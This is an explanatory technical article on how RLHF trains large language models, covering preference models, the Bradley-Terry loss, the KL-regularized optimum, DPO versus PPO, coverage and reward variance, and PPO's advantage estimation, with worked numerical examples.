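# Using RLHF to train large language models: pre-trained target and preference models, prompts and responses

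## The two models, the prompt and the response

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using people's judgments of its outputs. In reinforcement learning, a system tries something, receives a numerical rating of the result, and is adjusted to get higher ratings. For many tasks, such as giving good advice, nobody can write a formula for that rating, but most people who read two pieces of advice can say which they prefer. RLHF collects these choices, trains one model to predict them, and uses the predictions as ratings when training another model.

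RLHF for large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, involves two models. The target model, which RLHF is meant to change, takes a prompt (the text a user gives it) and generates a response. The preference model, which predicts people's choices, takes both the prompt and the response and outputs a single number, the score.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots using people's choices between video clips a second or two long. They trained one network to act and another to predict people's choices, and neither started from a pre-trained model. With language models, both start as copies or relatives of a model that has already learned from a huge body of text, so the human choices act on abilities the models already have.

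### What a pre-trained model does with a prompt

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. To generate text, software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again, until the model produces a special end token or the text hits a length limit. The probability of a whole text $s$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

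$$p_\theta(s) = \prod_{t} p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and $s_{<t}$ for everything before position $t$. Pre-training adjusts the weights to make this probability high for text that people have written, most of it from the web.

That objective doesn't refer to what a user wants. According to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), its model GPT-3 could produce untruthful or toxic text partly because it had learned to predict the next word in internet text rather than to do safely what a user asks. In one sample that OpenAI published, the prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. That continuation is sensible, since the prompt could easily come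 from a list of exercises, but it is useless as an answer.

The failure can also be partial. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) gave Meta's pre-trained model Llama 3.1 405B the opening of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model correctly completed the sentence with George W. Bush, but then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through RLHF and other further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped. So the pre-trained model already contained the fact, but had not learned to give it and stop there.

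Pre-trained models vary widely in how often they answer a question. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) measured this for openly available models, with and without a template (fixed text that software wraps around the question). Models of the Qwen2.5 family answered every question without a template. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often without one, and both the DeepSeek and the Llama models answered more often with a suitable template. These answers were not necessarily correct.

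Accounts differ somewhat on how much the later training adds. OpenAI described its procedure as one that "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, because it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pre-training. Lambert also thinks that the pre-trained model sets most of the potential and later training draws it out, but expects this to remain true mainly of light training recipes, since developers now spend far more compute on the later stages than they did in 2022.

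### One prompt through the pipeline

The standard sequence of RLHF steps comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI paper that introduced InstructGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a real prompt from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on language models, as an example: "Do you know who the South African president is?"

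Supervised fine-tuning comes first. A hired contractor writes a good answer to the prompt, other contractors do the same for thousands of other prompts, and the developers train the pre-trained model further on the results. The objective is still next-token prediction, but the text now consists of requests followed by answers. Lambert points out that developers usually don't train the model to predict the prompt's tokens, so that it learns to produce responses and not to imitate users' questions. They also insert special tokens to mark where the user's text ends and the response begins.

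The model can now answer, though not always well. The developers next have it generate several responses to the same prompt. The responses differ because the model samples each token randomly. In the PRISM example, however, the two responses come from two different models. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, gave only the name Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's response.

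That choice becomes a record with three parts: the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. Zuma left office in 2018, so the preferred response is more accurate, but it is also longer, more polite and more cautious. The record does not include which of these qualities led to the choice. Researchers need many other comparisons to tell whether people were choosing accuracy or length.

Liu and colleagues favour asking contractors to choose between responses because comparing two responses is often much easier than writing an ideal one, and because tone, politeness or harmlessness rarely has a single correct version to copy. Comparisons are also quick to collect in bulk. Ouyang and colleagues had each contractor rank between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. These pairs overlap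 heavily, and when the team shuffled them into the data as if they were independent, the preference model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in a single training step solved the problem.

The developers then train the preference model on these records, and after that reinforcement learning can begin. Software draws a prompt, the target model writes a response, the preference model scores it, and the training algorithm adjusts the target model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The process then repeats with other prompts. No person writes an answer or makes a choice at this stage, and the reinforcement learning prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used had no human labels. Having a preference model is practical because people judge a limited number of responses once, and the model can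 then score as many new ones as the developers are able to generate.

The target model learns from the preference model's predictions of human judgment, including the mistaken ones. Developers guard against this with a KL penalty, which grows as the target model's response probabilities move away from their starting values. They can also ask people to compare the improved model's responses, train a new preference model on those comparisons and repeat the process.

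### How a language model becomes a preference model

A language model outputs probabilities over tokens, and a preference model has to output one number. The conversion is a small piece of surgery. Inside a transformer, the network design that modern language models share, each token position has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the network computes from that token and everything before it. In a language model a final layer turns the hidden state into one number for each token in the vocabulary, and these become the next-token probabilities. To make a preference model, developers remove that layer and attach a new one with a single output:

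$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\phi(x,y)$ the hidden state and $\eta$ the weights of the new layer. Liu and colleagues give the length of the hidden state as 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. A preference model built on LLaMA 7B therefore has about four thousand new weights and roughly seven billion pre-trained ones. Training on comparisons usually adjusts all of them, but nearly everything the preference model can do with language when this training begins comes from its starting model.

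The score comes from the last token because only the last position's hidden state draws on the whole response. Software often applies the new layer at every position, but the numbers from the other positions are meaningless. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reports that in trained preference models, the numbers are almost always negative at every position except the end-of-sequence token, where the valid score is. If a response ends without that token, the paper's implementation does not use the response's score to train the target model.

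There remains the problem that nobody has told the model what score any response deserves. The data contain only choices. A formula from statistics, the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, bridges the gap. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's share of their combined strength. Writing each strength as $e^{r}$, so that the score $r$ can be any number, gives

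$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Chess ratings rest on the same idea, as Christiano and colleagues noted when they used the formula on their video clips: the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of the game.

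Suppose the preference model gives the Ramaphosa response a score of 2 and the Zuma response a score of 1. The difference is 1, and $\sigma(1)$ is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a person will choose Ramaphosa 73% of the time. The training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice the person actually made:

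$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

The loss is $-\log 0.73$, or about 0.31, if the person chose Ramaphosa, and $-\log 0.27$, or about 1.31, if the person chose Zuma. The correction to the two scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the option the person did not choose, so it is 2.7 times as large if the person chose Zuma. Pairs that the model already predicts correctly and with confidence hardly change it.

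The formula uses only the difference between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, and a score of 2 on its own does not mean "good". Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own written answers averaged 0. Each comparison involves two responses to one prompt, so the loss never directly compares responses to different prompts.

The formula is a convenient approximation of how people choose. It treats choices as noisy, and the contractors who produced the InstructGPT data agreed with one another about 73% of the time (the match with the worked example is a coincidence). The formula fits less well when the gap between two scores is large, because the predicted probability approaches certainty while people still misread and misclick at some steady rate. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that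 a person answers at random. The usual loss for language models does not include such a term.

### The four models in a PPO run

The early RLHF papers on language models used proximal policy optimization (PPO) for reinforcement learning, an algorithm that limits how much the target model gains from changing a lot in a single update. Besides the target and preference models, a PPO run needs a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the target model from before reinforcement learning, and a value model, which predicts the final score from a partly written response. Most of these four models have several names in the literature.

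| Model | Names in the papers | What it supplies | Changes during reinforcement learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model | policy, actor | the response | yes |
| Reference model | reference policy, initial policy | its own probability for each token of that response | no |
| Preference model | reward model, reward function | one score for the finished response | no |
| Value model | critic, value function | a prediction of the final score at each token | yes |

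In one round of training on the question about South Africa, the target model writes a response. The reference model computes how probable each token of that response would have been before training began, which is used to calculate the KL penalty. The preference model scores the finished text. The value model estimates at each token how well the response will do, and PPO uses these estimates to work out which tokens did better or worse than expected. PPO then updates the target model and the value model.

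The preference model and the value model are easy to confuse because both read text and output numbers, and *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) notes that they typically share an architecture. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates them by what they evaluate, which is complete responses for the preference model and partial ones for the value model. Only the value model has to keep learning, because the value of a partial response depends on how the target model is likely to finish it, and the target model keeps changing. Some newer algorithms, such as GRPO, don't use a value model. GRPO instead compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt.

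The reference model is frozen only during a single round of training. *Safe RLHF* (2023) ran several rounds, using the supervised fine-tuned model as the reference in the first round and the model produced by that round as the reference in the second.

Papers also differ on what each model starts from. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), which also uses the term "target model", gives an example in which the target and reference models start from a fine-tuned model, and the preference and value models start from a pre-trained one. Ouyang and colleagues start the preference model from a supervised fine-tuned model with its final layer removed, and the value model from the preference model. The models can also differ in size. The largest InstructGPT target model had 175 billion parameters and its preference model had 6 billion, so they cannot have started from the same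 weights.

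## What the training objective implies about the starting model

Reinforcement learning trains the target model to write responses that the preference model scores highly, while the KL penalty discourages it from moving far from the reference model. A short calculation gives the best balance between the two, which depends heavily on what the starting model was already likely to write.

### The objective and its optimum

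Write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the target model's probability of giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the reference model's. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between them is the average, over responses the target model writes, of the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities. It is zero if the models agree on every response and positive otherwise. For each prompt, training tries to maximize

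$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average score, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference model. Both terms are averages over the same responses, so a single average can hold them:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}\right]$$

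The denominator is almost a probability distribution, except that its values don't add up to 1. Dividing by their total, $Z(x)$, fixes that:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the target model $\pi$, and the second is maximized when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. So the optimal probability of each response is its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

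Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses:

| Response | Reference probability | Score | Optimum at β = 1 | Optimum at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.59 |

At $\beta = 1$, response C gets a multiplier of $e^3$, about 20. That raises its probability from 1% to 12%, which is well below that of A, the response with the lowest score. Halving $\beta$ squares the multiplier to about 400, and C becomes the most likely response. A model that always wrote C would get the highest possible average score, 3, but its divergence would be $\log 100$, or about 4.6. At $\beta = 1$, its score minus its divergence would be −1.6, compared with 0.52 for the optimum.

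The effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score is equivalent to halving $\beta$. The Bradley-Terry formula relates that scale to human choices. In the example of the South African president, a gap of 1 between the scores meant that people would choose the Ramaphosa response 73% of the time, which is odds of 2.7 to 1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimum multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the Ramaphosa response rather than the Zuma response by the same 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is $e^{10}$, about 22,000, so a mild human preference becomes a near certainty.

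A response with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, whatever its score. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so exact zeros rarely occur, but very small probabilities have a similar effect. A response that starts at one in a million needs a score about $13\beta$ higher to become as likely as one that starts at 50%. This restricts answers less than individual wordings, because many wordings can express the same answer, and their combined probability can be large even when each one is very unlikely. If they all have the same score, their combined probability follows the same formula.

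Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of real answers, such as the explanation of the moon landing that GPT-3 failed to give, before scoring begins. The fine-tuned model usually becomes the reference model in the formula.

### Training as a Bayesian update

The optimum has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the strength of the evidence and rescales the result. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the pre-trained model as the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence and the trained model as the posterior. If the run includes supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned model is the prior instead.

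On this reading, the KL penalty is more than a safety device, because without it the best target model would put all of its probability on the single highest-scoring response. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite work on translation, summarization, dialogue and code in which training on scores alone made models repetitive or less fluent. A better preference model would not prevent this, because the collapse would happen even if the scores were perfect.

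Korbak and colleagues argue that a full range of responses is useful even when a user wants only the best summary, because it carries information about the model's uncertainty and because the single most probable output is often poor. They also argue that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for this kind of training. They attribute RLHF's success to matching a target distribution, since methods that do this without reinforcement learning work well, while maximizing scores without the penalty leads to collapse.

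The mathematics is undisputed. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof of the equivalence and notes that the same argument justifies variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian posteriors. It is less clear how much the Bayesian reading helps in practice. It does separate two possible failures, choosing the wrong target distribution and approximating the right one badly, and it connects training to methods that leave the weights unchanged, such as discarding unacceptable responses and sampling again.

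However, developers decide how much the "evidence" counts by choosing $\beta$, and the scores that serve as evidence are not observations of anything. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that with a very weak penalty, training updates the model almost as if the scores were absolute truth, while a strong penalty produces only a modest update. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account helps little in choosing such settings. Nor does it explain why the average score in Anthropic's earlier RLHF runs rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence.

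### Direct preference optimization

The formula for the optimum also works backwards. Divide the optimal model's probability for a response $y$ by the reference model's, and call the logarithm of the result the log-ratio, $\ell(y)$. Solving for the score then gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\ell(y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the three-response example with $\beta = 1$, the log-ratios are −0.52 for A, 0.48 for B and 2.48 for C. The gap is 1 between A and B and 2 between B and C, as in the original scores. The last term shifts every score for a prompt by the same amount, which does not affect the preferences because people's choices depend only on differences between scores. So the log-ratio of two language models' probabilities can serve as a preference model, and researchers have used such scores to compare model families.

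Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train a target model on human choices with no separate preference model and no reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, puts the log-ratio where the ordinary preference-model loss has a score. With $\ell_\theta$ for the log-ratio of the model in training, $y_w$ for the response the person preferred and $y_l$ for the other, the loss on one comparison is

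$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\ell_\theta(y_w) - \ell_\theta(y_l)]\big)$$

The term with $Z(x)$ has cancelled, so we don't need to sum over every possible response to compute it. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, under mild assumptions, a log-ratio can represent any set of scores up to a shift for each prompt, so the substitution loses nothing in principle.

At the start of training, the target and reference models are identical, so the predicted chance of the human choice is 50%. Each update makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely. The updates are larger for pairs that the log-ratios rank incorrectly, and when Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the model could degenerate. For the model to predict the Ramaphosa response with 73% confidence at $\beta = 0.1$, the relative probability of the two responses has to change by a factor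 of 22,000. If the preferred response has 50 tokens, this only requires making each of them 22% more likely.

DPO is much simpler to run than PPO. It needs no value model, and the target model doesn't have to generate responses during training, a step that is usually slow. Developers can also compute the reference model's probabilities once and store them, which Lambert says halves peak memory use.

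DPO also did better on quality in the original experiments. Rafailov and colleagues first trained a version of GPT-2 to write positive film reviews and used a sentiment classifier to supply the true scores. DPO reached a higher score than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true scores. They then had models summarize Reddit posts and asked GPT-4 to compare the results with human-written summaries. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries about 61% of the time and PPO's about 57%. In a direct comparison, people chose DPO's summaries over PPO's 58% of the time.

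These models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the PPO comparison was incomplete. For dialogue, the team tested a publicly available PPO model but could not find settings at which it beat a small model that had only been pre-trained. They therefore used the highest-scoring of 128 responses from a fine-tuned model as a rough substitute for PPO.

### Whether to keep a separate preference model

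DPO and PPO have the same optimum if the data are unlimited and the models can represent anything. The arguments for keeping a separate preference model concern what happens when the data or the models are limited.

One argument is that PPO trains on what the target model writes now, while standard DPO trains on a fixed set of responses, often from other models. The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between two responses. Lambert describes how training can make both less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The lost probability moves to other responses, which may include ones that nobody compared. Lambert considers this a possible reason for DPO's weaker results, but says its practical effect is not well understood.

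*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives another argument for a separate preference model, this one statistical. It considers a case in which the true score depends on only $k$ of a response's $d$ features. A separate preference model can exploit this simple structure, so its error after $n$ comparisons can shrink like $k \log d / n$. DPO's error shrinks no faster than $d/n$, because turning the scores into a target model's probabilities hides the structure. With 4,096 features of which 10 matter, the two expressions differ by a factor of about 50, ignoring constants. The result comes from a constructed task with linear models, so it shows that the advantage can exist but not how large it is for a real language model.

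Shi and colleagues also compare the two methods when one of the models is too limited, assuming unlimited data. If the preference model can represent the true scores but the target model cannot represent the optimum, the two-stage method does at least as well as DPO and sometimes better. If only the preference model is too limited, DPO does at least as well as the two-stage method. Either case could describe real training. InstructGPT's preference model was far smaller than its target model, which fits the second case. But judging a response may well be easier than writing one, which would favour a separate preference model.

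The best-known controlled comparison is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024). It started from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters, and trained it with each method on the same comparisons from five datasets. PPO scored higher on all five, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average across 11 benchmarks. It did better on coding (by 2.9 points), safety (2.3) and reasoning (1.3), but worse on truthfulness (by 2.5). The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the preference data.

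Newer assessments don't contradict this. In the November 2026 edition of his book, Lambert concludes from several reports that DPO and its variants still perform slightly worse than reinforcement learning. He expects the gap to persist because companies now invest heavily in reinforcement learning for reasoning and can use the same infrastructure for preferences. He nevertheless recommends that most practitioners start with DPO on comparisons made by AI models. Liu and colleagues favour a separate preference model when comparisons are scarce, and DPO when the target model can capture the structure of people's preferences.

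It is harder to say how much of PPO's lead comes from fresh samples. Online DPO generates new responses during training and collects new judgments of them, so it adds fresh samples without the rest of PPO. In 2024, Tülu 3's developers found it important that some of the responses in their DPO data came from the model they were training. But a year later, Olmo 3's and SmolLM 3's developers got good results by pairing preferred responses from a large Qwen 3 model with responses from a very small one. This suggests a clear difference in quality between the two responses can matter more than which model wrote them.

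### How likely good responses are at the start

If the optimum multiplies starting probabilities, it would be useful to know whether pre-training gives good responses enough probability to work with. The usual measure of pre-training, the average next-token loss, doesn't answer this well. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, propose another measure. Let $\pi_D$ be the distribution that the training text comes from and $\hat\pi$ the pre-trained model. Then

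$$\mathrm{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi_D}\left[\frac{\pi_D(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \ge N\right]$$

This is the share of responses, weighted by their frequency in the data, whose probability under the model is at least $N$ times too low. Despite the name, a low value is good.

The measure matters because of best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the best. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing a good response, 100 attempts will produce at least one 63% of the time, and 10 attempts will do so less than 10% of the time. Chen and colleagues prove that low $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed, assuming that each response either succeeds or fails and that the training text contains good responses reasonably often.

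Average loss can mislead because it depends on the mean of the log-ratio, while $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ depends on the extreme cases. If an event is so rare that it never appears in the training data, and the model gives it a probability of zero, the KL divergence from the data to the model is infinite. But $\mathrm{Cov}_N$ stays small because the model has missed only that one rare event. The main theorem shows that next-token prediction can achieve good coverage with an amount of data that doesn't explicitly depend on response length, whereas the KL divergence can grow in proportion to that length.

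Chen and colleagues also trained small models on a graph-reasoning task. As training went on, the KL divergence kept improving, but coverage sometimes got worse. For large $N$, coverage better predicted whether at least one of $N$ attempts would succeed. So the checkpoint with the lowest loss is not always the best starting point for later training, and they propose ways to select checkpoints for coverage instead.

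The theory has limits that matter for RLHF. It assumes that pre-training and later training use the same distribution of prompts, and most of it assumes that the model could in principle match the training text exactly. It also counts exact sequences of tokens, which is stricter than necessary when only the final answer matters. Most importantly, the proof covers best-of-N, not reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues say that nobody yet knows the minimum conditions for reinforcement learning to succeed, although experiments on starting models, covered in a later section, suggest that some form of coverage matters for it too.

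### How quickly training approaches the optimum

The formula for the optimum describes where training would end with exact calculations and unlimited time. A real run estimates each update from a few sampled responses. With four samples per prompt, a response with a starting probability of 1% will be absent 96% of the time, and the preference model can reward only responses that are sampled. This problem is somewhat less severe for language models, because an update that favours one response also changes the probabilities of similar ones.

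Even exact updates can be slow. If training could adjust each response separately, the first update to a response would be proportional to its current probability times its score minus the average score. In the three-response example, the average is 0.32, so the updates are about −0.22 for A, +0.20 for B and +0.03 for C. The first update is therefore about seven times as large for B as for C, even at $\beta = 0.5$, where C should end up the most likely.

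If B's score drops from 1 to 0.01, the ranking stays the same, so a test that only checks which response scores higher would show no difference. But A and B, which make up 99% of what the model writes, now have nearly equal scores, and the largest push falls from 0.22 to 0.03.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. The minimum time needed to improve by a given amount depends on the variance of the preference model's scores across the responses that the target model is likely to write. This time grows at least in proportion to the variance raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum ten times as long. Training with a perfectly accurate preference model can therefore be far slower than training with an inaccurate one. Which preference model works best also depends on the target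 model, since one target model may often write a pair of responses that another almost never writes. Best-of-N, by contrast, uses only the ranking of the responses, so a perfectly accurate preference model is always the best choice there.

To test this, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, using a strong existing preference model to stand in for human judgment. They trained five preference models on different mixtures of comparisons and built a sixth that ranked every pair correctly but gave similar scores to different responses. The target model improved much more slowly with the sixth than with less accurate preference models. After one epoch (one pass through the training prompts), the rise in true quality had a correlation of 0.83 with score variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the target model's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had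 the highest correlation, 0.94. These correlations are rough because there were so few preference models, and the negative one is partly due to deliberately including an accurate preference model that produced slow improvement.

High variance in a preference model's scores does not guarantee better responses. In experiments with four publicly available preference models and several target models, the preference model with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own scores but not in true quality, because it was inaccurate. Which of the four worked best depended on the target model. The proofs assume exact gradients and very small steps, and the results that compare preference models also assume that each response has its own adjustable probability. The experiments used ordinary sampling and still showed the predicted pattern.

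Many runs also stop long before the optimum. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that an explicit KL penalty often has much the same effect as stopping once the divergence reaches a chosen limit. At the same divergence, the penalty can produce a higher score from the preference model, but it doesn't improve true quality further.

Stopping early can even help, because the optimum depends on the preference model's scores, which can be wrong. Suppose that C's score of 3 was a mistake and people would have rated it no higher than A. With $\beta = 0.5$, the mistaken score leads the optimum to give C 59% of the probability, when the correct score would give it less than 1%. A short run might hardly sample C, while a longer one would sample it and raise its probability. Razin and colleagues saw something similar on a larger scale. In the first epochs, some imperfect preference models improved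 true quality faster than training on the true scores did. With longer training, however, the gains levelled off sooner and could reverse, a form of over-optimization that researchers have measured across model sizes.

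## How one score for a whole response becomes a training signal

The preference model gives a single score to a response that may contain hundreds of tokens. Training has to use that score to change the probability of each token, and the algorithms differ mainly in how they divide credit among the tokens.

### One action or many

Reinforcement learning describes a task in terms of states, actions and rewards. A system in some state takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. Text generation fits this description in two ways.

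One way to turn the score into a training signal is to treat the whole response as a single action. The prompt is the state, the score is the reward, and the task ends after that one action. Researchers call this a contextual bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a nickname for a slot machine, which gives one payout per play, and "contextual" means that the choice of action depends on the situation, which here is the prompt.

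The alternative is to treat each token as an action, with the prompt and the tokens so far as the state. This is a Markov decision process, so the next state depends only on the current state and the action. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists some unusual features of this process. Each action is a choice from the whole vocabulary, which has 32,000 tokens in the LLaMA models. Each state is a text, so a system needs pre-training to represent it well. A robot may slip when it takes a step, but here the next state involves no chance, because each action just adds the chosen token to the text.

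Choosing tokens one by one amounts to choosing a whole response, because only the target model's choices affect how the response develops and the score arrives only at the end. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes the token-level process as equivalent to a contextual bandit. The probabilities also agree, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

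The token-level description does add one thing, which is the option of giving some tokens in a response more credit than others.

### The reward at each token

The score arrives at the end, but software can calculate the KL penalty at every token. The usual reward for token $t$ of a response with $T$ tokens is

$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t = T \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

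Suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and a three-token response gets a score of 2. The target model gave the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8, and the reference model gave them 0.25, 0.9 and 0.9. The first token's reward is $-0.07$ because its probability has doubled. The second token's reward is 0 because its probability hasn't changed. The third token's reward is 0.01, because it has become less likely, plus the score of 2. The total reward, $R(x,y)$, is 1.94.

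The average of this total over the target model's responses equals the objective from the previous section. Only the last reward contains information about quality. Shen and colleagues note that software computes these rewards once, when the target model writes the response, and keeps them fixed for all the updates that use that response.

### The policy gradient and its baseline

For one prompt, the average that training tries to raise is $\sum_y \pi(y \mid x) R(x,y)$. Nobody can compute this sum, because there are far too many possible responses. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \pi = \pi\, \nabla \log \pi$, where $\nabla$ is the gradient, the direction in which to change the weights. So

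$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(x,y)\, \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big]$$

The right-hand side is an average over the target model's own responses, so a sample of them gives an estimate. The algorithm generates some responses, finds the direction that would make each one more likely, and moves in that direction in proportion to $R$. This is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. ($R$ also depends on the weights through the KL penalty, but the extra term averages to zero.)

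The estimate is correct on average but can be extremely noisy. Suppose the target model is equally likely to give the Ramaphosa response and the Zuma response, and their scores are 102 and 101, which are equivalent to 2 and 1. Let the probability of the Ramaphosa response be $\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is a single adjustable number. The gradient of the log-probability is then 0.5 for Ramaphosa and −0.5 for Zuma. A single sample gives an estimate of 51 or −50.5, while the true gradient is their average, 0.25.

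The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b$ from $R$. This leaves the average unchanged, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[b\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = b \sum_y \nabla \pi(y \mid x) = b\, \nabla 1 = 0$$

With a baseline of 101.5, both samples in the example give exactly 0.25. A baseline can't remove all the noise in a real model, but it stops the arbitrary zero point of the scores from dominating the update. The difference between the reward and the baseline is the advantage, which measures how much better a response did than expected. Most of the algorithms that follow estimate the advantage in different ways.

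### PPO step by step

In each round of PPO, the target model writes a batch of responses, and software records the probability of every token and computes the rewards described above.

Let $V(s_t)$ be the value model's prediction, just before token $t$, of the total reward still to come. The change in the prediction, plus any reward received along the way, is

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

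Suppose the response "Jacob Zuma", followed by the end token, gets a score of 1. Suppose also that each name is one token and there is no KL penalty. The value model predicts 1.5 after the prompt, 1.1 after "Jacob" and 1.0 after "Zuma". The three values of $\delta$ are then −0.4, −0.1 and 0, so most of the drop comes at "Jacob", where the answer went wrong. A whole-response method with the same baseline of 1.5 would give all three tokens −0.5.

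PPO then combines these changes into an advantage for each token, using a formula called generalized advantage estimation:

$$A_t = \delta_t + \lambda \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The setting $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how much PPO relies on the value model. At $\lambda = 0$, each token's advantage depends only on the next change in the value model's prediction. Relying on the prediction in this way, called bootstrapping, reduces noise but builds the value model's mistakes into the update. At $\lambda = 1$, the changes add up to the rewards actually received minus $V(s_t)$. The value model is then only a baseline, so its mistakes add noise without biasing the average update.

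Generating responses is slow, so PPO reuses each batch for several updates. The target model changes with every update, and the old responses represent it less and less well. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between a token's current probability and its probability when the target model wrote it, and maximizes the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

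where the clip function holds $\rho_t$ between the two limits. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a token that had a probability of 10% and a positive advantage gains nothing from rising above 12%. If its advantage is negative, it gains nothing from falling below 8%. This limit starts afresh in each round, whereas the KL penalty applies to the total change since reinforcement learning began.

Finally, training adjusts the value model to reduce its squared error on the batch, and the cycle starts again.

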